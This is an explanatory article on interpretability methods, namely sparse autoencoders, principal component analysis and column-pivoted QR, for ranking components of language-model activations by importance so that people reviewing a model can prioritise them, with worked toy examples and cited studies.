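# Ordered decompositions of neural network activations and their use in deciding what to review

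## What an ordered decomposition of activations is

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token before it predicts the next one. A decomposition splits the activations into components that people can look at one by one. An ordered decomposition also ranks the components by importance, so that people with limited time can start with the most important ones. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, need such rankings because there are so many components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used a decomposition with 425,984 components for one of the smaller models in Google's open Gemma family. A full-time reviewer who spent a minute on each component would need about three and a half years.

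### Activations, directions and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The activation at a layer is the vector of numbers that the network computes there for one token. Most of the work on decompositions takes this vector from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. The stream is a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer takes a linear projection of the total as its input and adds its own output back in, so after layer ℓ the activation is

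x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

where e is the embedding and o₁ to o_ℓ are the outputs of the layers so far. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and 2,304 and 4,096 in the Gemma and Llama models that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) examined.

An activation with 768 entries is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Concepts often seem to correspond to directions. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have generalised this into the linear representation hypothesis, which is that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept, and each weight measures how strongly its concept is present. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept. *Feature Superposition in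 Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes evidence that some models place days and months on circles, which take up two dimensions each, though researchers dispute how to interpret those circles.

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, at a place in the network where the architecture makes the coordinates special. Inside many layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with the coordinates. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices on either side to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so in theory the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively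 attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

### Why one neuron serves several concepts

A neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept, so the neurons are not a ready-made decomposition into concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

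A neuron can look polysemantic just because the directions that represent concepts are rotated away from the neuron axes. If two neurons represent two concepts along perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the neuron axes, then each neuron responds to both concepts. No information is lost, and rotating the axes to match the two directions separates the concepts again.

Superposition is harder to undo. In superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In the smallest case, a layer with one dimension holds two concepts. Suppose each concept is present on a small share p of tokens, independently of the other, and the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. Then h is positive when only the first concept is present and negative when only the second is. A readout that uses the sign of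 h fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on p² of tokens. Shi and colleagues calculate that this readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. A linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the concepts are, so recovering more depends on a nonlinear step (here, cutting off the negative values) as well as on rarity.

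The same method works in larger spaces. In a plane, three directions 120 degrees apart can carry three concepts whose strengths are never negative, and the readout is exact whenever only one concept is active. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

At least small networks learn these arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. A real layer has plenty of room for such arrangements, because the number of almost perpendicular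 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Polysemanticity in a large trained model can come from superposition, rotated axes or accidents of training, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes. If superposition accounts for any of it, rare concepts are the least likely to have a neuron of their own, because they are seldom active at the same time and so can share dimensions with little interference. A reviewer looking for something that a model does only occasionally should therefore expect to find it mixed in with other things.

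### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually separate overlapping concepts with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network trained on a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths, z = σ(Ux + b), where U and b are learned and σ sets most of the entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where c is a constant offset and each column of D is a fixed direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of nonzero strengths small, either through a penalty or by allowing only the K largest. Each entry of the list, together with its column of D, is called a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer this word to "feature" in *Gemma Scope 2* because what the SAE has learned may differ from the concepts that the model represents.

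The person who trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has, so the number is a poor guide to how many concepts are in the model. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* have about 43 latents for every dimension of the activation, and the Gemma dictionaries have about 7. *Gemma Scope 2* offers dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents for the same family of models. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million ever fired. Google's interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, even as it released this large new set. SAEs remain a common source of components, and the problem of ordering is worst for them.

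### What a decomposition is, and what an ordering adds

Stated generally, a decomposition writes every activation as

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

where the vectors d₁ to d_M stay the same for all tokens and the strengths z₁ to z_M change from token to token. If the d's are the coordinate axes, the components are single coordinates. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, uses perpendicular d's and so can return at most as many components as there are dimensions. An SAE has no such limit. All of these describe the same activations, and none is correct simply because it adds up. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat decomposition as the beginning of a longer procedure: researchers then describe what each component does and check whether the description holds. With hundreds of thousands of components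 they can't describe them all, and somebody has to decide which to describe first.

The SAE itself doesn't help with that decision, because the order of its latents is arbitrary. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that shuffling an ordinary SAE's latents in any way, encoder and decoder together, gives exactly the same reconstructions. An ordering ranks the latents by a stated measure, and its most obvious benefit is giving a reviewer a place to start.

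The ordering also lets a reviewer stop after the first k components, the prefix, and report what share of the measure they hold. How useful this is depends on how fast the measure falls with rank. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of several SAEs on Gemma 2 2B by mean squared strength, and found that over the middle of the ranking it fell roughly in proportion to one over the rank, or somewhat faster, with a sharper drop at the end. If it fell exactly as one over the rank in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first 1,000, or 1.5% of the list, would hold about 64% of the total. More than a third of the total would still be spread over the 64,536 latents the reviewer had not examined.

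The remaining benefit of an ordering is that it gives components names people can compare between runs. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds number their latents differently, and they don't even contain all the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others. A note that latent 512 is harmless therefore doesn't help a colleague working with another run. If both runs put their components in the same order, "the twelfth component" means the same thing in each, and a note about it applies to both. This is one motive for the ordered SAE in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), whose training pushes each latent towards a definite position. Such names are reliable only to the extent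 that the runs agree, which someone has to measure.

### Four meanings of "important"

In their toy experiments, Elhage and colleagues assigned each feature an importance, which was its weight in the training objective. Errors on heavily weighted features therefore increased the loss more. A trained language model has no such weights for its features, so a reviewer has to measure importance, which can mean at least four quantities. For a component with a direction of length one, let z be its strength on a token, and let Δ be the size of the change that removing the component causes in the model's output on that token.

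A component can be important because its strength z has a large variance, Var(z), so that it accounts for much of how activations differ between tokens. If the component's average strength is zero, its variance equals its energy, the mean of z². Energy depends on both how strong a component is and how often it is active. A component with strength 1 on every token has an energy of 1, and so does a component with strength 10 on one token in 100 and 0 on the rest.

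Firing frequency is the share of tokens on which z is nonzero. It suits SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens, but it can't distinguish between components that are nonzero on every token, as most ordinary directions are. When Peter and Søgaard truncated their dictionaries, keeping the latents with the highest energy gave better reconstructions than keeping those that fired most often, at every length they tried. Energy is therefore the better guide for reconstructing activations, though that isn't usually a reviewer's goal.

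The other two meanings concern the output. The average effect is the mean of Δ over all tokens. The effect when firing is the mean of Δ over only those tokens where the component is active. Removing a component that is already at zero changes nothing, so the two are linked:

average effect = share of tokens on which it fires × effect when it fires

Components that behave very differently can have the same product of frequency and effect size. A component that fires on one token in 10,000 and shifts the output by 50 has an average effect of 0.005, as does one that fires on half of all tokens and shifts the output by 0.01. Someone explaining the model's everyday behaviour can treat the two as equal, but someone worried about a rare and serious failure can't.

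A component that is large in the activations does not necessarily have a large effect on the output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. For almost the same loss in the model's predictions, the ordinary SAE needed about 69 active latents per token and the output-trained one about 28. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the output-trained SAE may get its result by a different route through the later layers, but it suggests that an ordinary SAE uses many of its latents for structure that matters little to the model's predictions.

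All four quantities are averages over a sample of text, and the two effect measures also depend on which output the reviewer picks, such as the probability of a particular word. The sample matters most for rare components. If a component has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on each token, it never fires in about 37% of samples of 10,000 tokens, and in those samples it scores zero on every measure.

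### A toy layer

A small artificial example lets the reader work out by hand how the meanings differ. The layer has three components, A, B and C, which vary independently and lie on three perpendicular axes. Its output is a single number, 0.01A + 0.5B + 2C.

| Component | Strength on a token | Change in output per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 0.01 |
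| B | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 on one token in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 2 |

This layer is much easier to decompose than a real one. Nothing is in superposition, the right components are known in advance, and the output is a weighted sum, so only the ranking of the components is open to dispute.

### The reviewer's task

When working with a real model, the reviewer first chooses a decomposition. This choice limits every later step, because a ranking can't include a component that the decomposition failed to separate. The reviewer then ranks the components by variance, effect on the output or some other stated measure. Before relying on the ranking, the reviewer checks whether a second run gives the same order and whether the components near the top influence the model's behaviour. People then examine as many components as they have time for, and get less far down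 the list if each review takes longer. Finally, the reviewer reports what the examined components do, which measure was used to rank them, and how much of the list nobody examined.

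## Ranking directions by variance with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which statisticians have used since Karl Pearson described it in 1901, ranks directions by variance alone. It needs only a sample of the network's activations. PCA computes the directions instead of starting from neurons or SAE latents, so one calculation gives both the decomposition and the ordering.

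### The procedure

1. Run the model on a collection of text and record the activation at one layer for each of N tokens. Stack these as the rows of a matrix X with N rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in an activation.
2. Compute the average activation μ and subtract it from every row. Statisticians call this step centring.
3. Form the covariance matrix S = XᵀX / N, which has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and each other entry measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
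4. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the directions v, of length one, that S stretches without turning: Sv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first.

The strength of a direction v on a given token is z = vᵀ(x − μ), and the variance of z over the whole sample is vᵀSv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, look for the unit vector v that maximizes this variance. This v must satisfy Sv = λv, so it is an eigenvector of S, and the variance along it is λ. Activations therefore vary most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and the components are mutually perpendicular.

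For GPT-2, S has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, regardless of the number of tokens. PCA has no random starting point, so two people who analyse the same activations normally get the same list. The signs may differ, with one person getting v and the other −v, because both satisfy the equation.

### Why every prefix is optimal

A reviewer who keeps only the first k components rebuilds each activation as μ + z₁v₁ + … + z_k v_k. The average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out, λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other set of k directions gives a smaller error.

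To see why, take any k perpendicular directions of length one, and let w_i be the squared length of the part of v_i that lies in the space they span. Each w_i is between 0 and 1, and they add up to k. The k directions capture a variance of w₁λ₁ + … + w_dλ_d. This sum is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each have weight 1, which happens when the directions span the same space as v₁ to v_k.

The argument works for every k, so the best eleven-dimensional space is the best ten-dimensional space plus one more direction. A reviewer who planned to read ten components and finds time for an eleventh doesn't have to start again. Statisticians sometimes rotate the first k components among themselves to make them easier to interpret, but Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the rotated components can look quite different when k increases by one.

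The usual summary of the first k components is their share of the total variance, (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). Many analysts stop at 70%, a cutoff that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective. The number of components needed to reach it varies widely. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), three components explained more than 90% of the variance in six of eight measurements on small transformers trained on a simple random process. In the language model that *Fresh in memory* (2025) examined, ten components explained less than 30%, and low-variance directions carried a readable signal of how recently the model had learned something.

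The theorem concerns squared error in the activations and implies nothing about the model's output. In GPT-2, two dimensions can account for 90% of the variance, but *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions.

### The toy layer, ranked by variance

In the toy layer, A, B and C vary independently along perpendicular axes. The covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, and its eigenvectors are the three axes. C equals 3 on one token in 1,000, so its mean square is 0.009, and its variance is almost the same because its mean is only 0.003.

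| Component | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 91.7% |
| B | 9 | 8.3% |
| C | about 0.009 | 0.008% |

PCA finds the right components here and ranks them A, B, C. A reviewer who stopped at 70% of the variance would read only A, and one who stopped at 99.9% would read A and B but not C. Yet C changes the output by 6 whenever it is active, while A typically changes it by about 0.1.

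C would not rank above B even if it fired more often. At strength 3, its variance peaks at 2.25, when it fires on half of all tokens. C could rank higher if it fired more strongly, because variance grows with the square of strength. If it still fired on one token in 1,000 but at strength 317, it would rank first, above A.

### Choices that change the ranking

Real models contain components like the last version of C. Many models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) recomputed PCA at a middle layer of several models after excluding the first token of each text, and again after also excluding special tokens, such as markers for the start of a text. The table gives the first component's share of the variance each time.

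| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the first component accounts for nearly all the variance when the first token of each text is included, but very little when it is dropped. In Qwen, dropping the first token makes almost no difference, so a reviewer can't assume that this solves the problem. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) often leaves out first-position activations because they are large enough to hide all the detail in the rest. A ranking made without them doesn't cover what the model does at the first token.

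The first component's share of the variance also depends on how the text is divided. When Delisle and Tan fed Pythia-160M separate chunks of 128 tokens, the first component at one middle layer accounted for 88% of the variance. This fell to 33% when they joined texts into sequences of 2,049 tokens.

The first component's share of the variance can depend just as much on the layer. In Pythia-160M, counting layers from 0, the share was 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It was still 64% after the last layer, but fell to 6% after the model's final normalisation step, which rescales each token's activation. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so the dominant direction is a product of training.

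Changing the corpus reorders the components because it changes how often each concept appears. Suppose a model's activations on Python tokens are 10 units further along one direction than its activations on other tokens. If half of the tokens are Python, the variance along that direction is 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. If 1% of the tokens are Python, the variance is about 1. A researcher can use this effect by building a sample in which the concept of interest varies and little else does.

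Without the centring step, PCA uses S + μμᵀ in place of the covariance matrix S and ranks directions by energy instead of variance. A coordinate that equalled 20 on every token would have a variance of zero and an energy of 400, so it would outrank A in the toy layer even though it doesn't distinguish any token from another. Jolliffe and Cadima report that the two versions are often more similar than one might expect, but a large constant like this one would still rank first.

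Analysts can also rescale the coordinates, usually by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in a review also titled *Principal Component Analysis*, treat rescaling as the first and most important decision. Their example is a table of countries in which life expectancy is in years and several other variables run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, life expectancy would dominate the analysis just because of its units.

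The case for rescaling is weaker with activations, because their coordinates don't have different units. In the toy layer, rescaling would give A, B and C a variance of 1 each, so PCA could no longer rank them. It would also make the result depend on the coordinate axes, which in the residual stream are arbitrary in theory. Ordinary PCA doesn't depend on the axes, because rotating the whole stream rotates the components with it and leaves their variances unchanged.

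### What a reviewer reads

When there are few variables, an analyst can interpret a component from its entries. In Jolliffe and Cadima's analysis of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, all nine entries of the first component have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second component contrasts length with height and width, so it measures shape. An analyst can't interpret a component this way when it has 768 entries, most of them nonzero and none meaningful by itself.

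The reviewer instead computes z for every token in a sample, sorts the tokens by z, and reads the surrounding text at both ends of the list. If the passages at one end have something in common that the passages at the other end lack, that difference is a first guess at what the component represents.

The texts at both ends of a PCA component matter because the component, unlike a typical SAE latent, takes negative as well as positive values. For example, the one-dimensional layer that stored two rare concepts as h = f₁ − f₂ has only one component, with texts about one concept at the top and texts about the other at the bottom. A reviewer who read only the top texts would conclude that the layer held a single concept.

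The top texts can also mislead if the component tracks something other than content. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) applied PCA to image models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Several of the leading components responded mainly to a patch's position rather than its content. The test was to average a component's response at each location over many images and look for a pattern. Reviewers of a language model can run the same check by averaging z at each token position over many texts.

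### How PCA mixes concepts

The toy layer is an easy case because its components are uncorrelated and have very different variances. Suppose instead that a layer represents legal vocabulary and formal tone along two perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 4. Legal texts tend to be formal, so the two strengths have a covariance of 2. The covariance matrix is

S = [4 2; 2 4]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its eigenvalues are 6 and 2. The eigenvector for 6 is (1, 1)/√2, the sum of the two concepts, and the eigenvector for 2 is (1, −1)/√2, their difference. The first component holds 75% of the variance and matches neither concept. At one end a reviewer would find formal legal texts and at the other casual texts about everyday matters, and might reasonably describe the component as "official documents". The second component would have formal writing without legal terms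 at one end, and informal writing about the law at the other.

The concepts mix less when their variances differ. If the concepts have variances a and b, with a the larger, and covariance c, the first component lies at an angle θ from the concept with the larger variance, where tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b). With variances of 9 and 4 and a covariance of 2, the angle is about 19 degrees. If the variances are equal, any positive covariance gives an angle of 45 degrees.

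The matrix above could also have come from a different layer, in which the two concepts vary independently, each with a variance of 4, and their directions are 60 degrees apart, 30 degrees on either side of (1, 1)/√2. The variance along (1, 1)/√2 is then 2 × 4 × cos² 30° = 6, and the variance along (1, −1)/√2 is 2 × 4 × sin² 30° = 2, so the eigenvalues and eigenvectors are the same as before. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it returns the same two components for both layers, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether the concepts are correlated or their directions aren't orthogonal.

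PCA may not recover two concepts' directions even when the directions are perpendicular and the concepts are uncorrelated. If both concepts have a variance of 4, every direction in their plane has a variance of 4, so the axes that PCA returns there are arbitrary. If the variances are close but not equal, small differences between samples can rotate the axes a long way. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) states that PCA recovers the true directions of independent sources, up to sign, if those directions are perpendicular and all the variances are distinct.

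Independent component analysis, a related method, looks for strengths that are statistically independent, which is stricter than uncorrelated. It can separate components of equal variance if at most one of them is Gaussian. But it can't recover the size of each component and conventionally sets every variance to one, so it can't rank components by variance. Kanavati and colleagues propose a hybrid that separates components of equal variance and still ranks by variance. A reviewer who uses ordinary PCA gets a well-defined ranking of directions, but each direction may combine several concepts.

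### More concepts than dimensions

PCA returns at most one component per dimension, so it can find no more than 768 in GPT-2's residual stream. If the layer holds more than 768 concepts in superposition, some of them can't have their own component. The three concepts that share a plane at 120 degrees from one another are a simple example. If they vary independently with equal variance s², the variance is 1.5s² in every direction of the plane. PCA then returns two arbitrary axes in that plane, and we can't tell from the eigenvalues that there are three concepts.

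Sharkey and colleagues cite this limit as a key reason why PCA and similar methods are no longer the predominant way to decompose language models, and why researchers turned to sparse dictionaries. Dictionaries also reconstruct activations better for the same number of active components. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs that used 64 latents per token with PCA restricted to 64 components, measuring how much of the variance outside the dominant first component each left unexplained. The SAEs did better, though they still left 12% to 33% unexplained. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem because the theorem applies to one fixed set of directions for all tokens, while an SAE can use a different 64 latents on each token.

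### Where researchers still use PCA

Researchers still commonly use PCA when they want a summary of a sample, not a full list of concepts. For example, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts how many dimensions the activations occupy by tracking how the cumulative share of variance rises with each added component.

Researchers can also use principal component analysis to look for a dominant axis in activations from carefully chosen prompts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varied the time horizon in its prompts and correlated each component with the logarithm of that horizon. At key positions, the first component explained 44% to 71% of the variance and the second explained 16% to 30%. Plots of the leading components showed a curve, but according to the paper, a two-dimensional plot of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort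 its shape.

The most developed recent example is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studies the characters that chatbots play. Lu and colleagues instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model took on the role, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and ran PCA on those vectors. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among them.

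The researchers interpreted each component by looking at the roles at its extremes. In Gemma, the first component had bohemian, trickster and bard at one end and engineer, analyst and researcher at the other. The first components of the other two models were similar, with correlations above 0.92 between models. The ordinary assistant character was close to one extreme of the first component and nearer the middle on the next nine. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. This result is better evidence for the interpretation than the list of roles alone.

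The later components were less clear. Gemma's third component was nearly perpendicular to the third in the other two models, and the researchers put question marks beside their labels for it. The ranking also applies only to this sample of roles. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of the role space explained between 19% and 34% of the variance, and the rest probably reflected the content and syntax of the answers.

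For their main experiments, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average activation of the ordinary assistant, and used the resulting direction instead of the first component. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71. They recommend this difference to anyone repeating the work on another model, because the direction of greatest variance there may not separate the assistant from other characters.

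## Ranking existing neurons and latents with pivoted QR

PCA components are new directions, and each may combine several concepts. A reviewer may prefer to read neurons or SAE latents, which already exist and need only a ranking. Ranking them by energy is easy, but two neurons that do nearly the same thing can both rank near the top, so the reviewer reads the same thing twice. Column-pivoted QR, which Peter Businger and Gene Golub published in 1965, ranks each neuron by how much it adds to the neurons already chosen.

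*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for reading neurons. It found that a transformer's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its feed-forward blocks as with SAE latents. About 100 of these neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

### The greedy procedure

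Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row for each of N tokens and one column for each of n neurons.

1. Compute the norm of each column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and choose the column with the largest norm.
2. From every other column, subtract its projection onto the chosen one. The projection is the part that a multiple of the chosen column can reproduce.
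3. Choose the column with the largest remaining norm, subtract the projections onto what remained of it, and repeat.

After k steps the procedure has factorised the matrix as

XP = [Q₁ Q₂] [R₁₁ R₁₂; 0 R₂₂]

where P reorders the columns so that the k chosen ones come first. The columns of Q₁ have length one and are mutually perpendicular. R₁₁ has k rows and k columns, with zeros below its diagonal, and R₂₂ describes what remains of the columns not yet chosen.

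The absolute value of r_jj, the j-th diagonal entry of R, is the norm of the j-th chosen neuron's remainder, which is what is left of its activations after subtracting their projection onto the neurons chosen earlier. These absolute values never increase, because each step chooses the neuron with the largest remainder. After a reviewer has read the first k neurons, a weighted sum of them can therefore reproduce any unread neuron on this sample with an error no larger than the absolute value of the next diagonal entry. This limit applies to each neuron separately, so the total error can still be large. If 10,000 unread neurons each have a remainder of norm 0.1, the squared norms add up to 100.

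As described, the procedure starts from energy. Centring the columns first makes it start from variance instead, as with PCA.

### Four neurons

Suppose a sample has three tokens and a layer has four neurons, whose activations on those tokens are (3, 0, 0), (2.9, 0.1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The table shows each neuron's remaining norm at each step.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Choice |
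|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.90 | 2 | 1 | Neuron 1 |
| 2 | – | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Neuron 3 |
| 3 | – | 0 | – | 1 | Neuron 4 |

Ranking by norm gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while pivoted QR gives 1, 3, 4, 2. Neuron 2 drops to the end because it nearly duplicates neuron 1, and neuron 3 accounts for the small difference between the two. A reviewer with time for two neurons would review neurons 1 and 2 under the first ranking and 1 and 3 under the second.

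The two pairs have the same squared error. Neuron 3 equals 20 times neuron 2 minus 19.3 times neuron 1, so neurons 1 and 2 also reproduce everything except neuron 4. But this estimate of neuron 3 depends on a difference of 0.1 between two large numbers, so an error of 0.1 in neuron 2 would change it by 2. Estimating neuron 2 from neurons 1 and 3, as 0.967 times neuron 1 plus 0.05 times neuron 3, keeps small errors small. Pivoted QR therefore helps most when someone has to use or understand the chosen neurons one at a time.

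### Compared with PCA

In this example, the first direction that PCA finds without centring gives neurons 1 and 2 weights of 0.72 and 0.70, and the other neurons weights near zero. It leaves a total squared error of 5.004. Neuron 1 alone leaves 5.010, so choosing a single real neuron instead of the PCA direction increases the error by only 0.006.

The loss of captured variance is larger when neurons are correlated but not duplicates. Suppose that legal vocabulary and formal tone, which PCA mixed in the earlier example, each have their own neuron, again with variances of 4 and a covariance of 2. The first principal component captures 75% of the variance. Pivoted QR has to start with one of the neurons. If it picks the legal one, that neuron accounts for its own variance of 4 and for 2²/4 = 1 of the other's, or 5 out of 8 (62.5%). But the reviewer then reads about legal vocabulary and formal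 tone separately, instead of their sum and their difference.

This advantage depends on the neurons having clear meanings. Pivoted QR doesn't separate concepts that share a neuron, so a polysemantic neuron is as hard to read after the ranking as before. It also doesn't help with rare components. In the toy layer, A, B and C vary independently, so pivoted QR has no redundancy to remove and ranks them A, B, C, as PCA does.

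### How badly the greedy choice can go

Choosing the k columns that best represent a whole matrix is called column subset selection. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) notes that finding the best subset is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect an efficient method that always finds it. Pivoted QR picks the best next column at each step and doesn't reconsider earlier choices.

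The standard guarantees compare its error with the smallest error that any k directions could achieve. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of X. For centred data, σᵢ² is N times the i-th PCA eigenvalue. If we measure the error by its own largest singular value, the smallest possible error is σ_{k+1}, which PCA attains. The last column of the table uses n = 11,008, the number of neurons in a feed-forward layer of Llama-2 7B, and k = 100.

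| Method | Largest possible error, as a multiple of σ_{k+1} | In this layer |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 1 |
| Pivoted QR | 2ᵏ√(n − k) | about 10³² |
| Strong rank-revealing QR, with f = 2 | √(1 + f²k(n − k)) | about 2,100 |

A QR factorisation is rank-revealing if the smallest singular value of R₁₁ is close to σ_k and the largest of R₂₂ is close to σ_{k+1}. "Close" means within a factor that grows no faster than a polynomial in k and n, so a factor of 2ᵏ is too large. The strong version, which Ming Gu and Stanley Eisenstat introduced in 1996, applies the same standard to all the singular values. It also requires the coefficients in R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂, which rebuild the unchosen columns from the chosen ones, to be at most f in size.

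*Randomized strong rank-revealing QR for column subset selection and low-rank matrix approximation* (Grigori and Xue, 2025) describes how the algorithm achieves this. It starts with ordinary pivoted QR, then looks for a swap between a chosen column and an unchosen one that would multiply the volume of the chosen set by more than f. This is the volume of the box whose edges are the chosen columns. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 span an area of 0.3, while neurons 1 and 3 span an area of 6, so replacing neuron 2 with neuron 3 multiplies the area by 20. The algorithm repeats such swaps until none are left. With f = 2, the Llama-2 layer would need at most 106 swaps.

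The best-known failure of ordinary pivoting is a matrix that William Kahan constructed in the 1960s. Its version with three columns, for one choice of its parameters, is

(1, 0, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0), (−0.8, −0.48, 0.36)

All three columns have norm 1, so they tie for the first choice. After the first column is chosen, the other two both have a remainder of 0.6, so they tie again. If ties go to the earlier column, the procedure takes the first two columns, which span an area of 0.6, although the last two span 0.94. For larger matrices, *How to reveal the rank of a matrix?* (Damle, Glas and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the procedure takes the first k of k + 1 columns, replacing the first with the last multiplies the volume by at least 0.8 × 1.8ᵏ⁻¹ for these parameters, which is more than two trillion when k = 50.

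Such matrices seem to be rare. When Damle and colleagues used pivoted QR to choose 20 of 50 columns in each of 10,000 random matrices, no single exchange would have multiplied the volume by more than 1.42. Random columns are an easy test because they are seldom near-duplicates, but *Fast Parallel Randomized QR with Column Pivoting Algorithms* (2018) reports that a similar safeguard never triggered an exchange on practical data. A reviewer can compute the largest gain from a single exchange for their own ranking, which is much more informative than a bound of 10³².

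The stronger guarantees also have a disadvantage for people who read down a list, because an exchange can remove a neuron they have already read. Ordinary pivoted QR only adds neurons, so its first eleven are its first ten plus one more. *Computing Strong Rank-Revealing Factorizations for Matrices with Orthonormal Rows* (Damle, 2026) analyses a hybrid that has the same problem. The hybrid computes the k leading PCA directions and then applies a modified pivoting rule to the neurons' weights in them. Its error is at most √(1 + k(n − k)) times the best possible, but the weights depend on k, so a larger budget can drop neurons that a smaller one included. Ordinary pivoting is usually the better choice for a reviewer who doesn't know in advance how many neurons they will have time to read.

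### Pruning networks with real neurons

Most of the evidence about pivoted QR in neural networks comes from pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. The usual tool is the interpolative decomposition, which approximates a matrix by some of its own columns and a table of coefficients. If X₁ holds the k chosen columns and X₂ the rest, then

X₂ ≈ X₁ R₁₁⁻¹ R₁₂

and R₂₂ gives the error.

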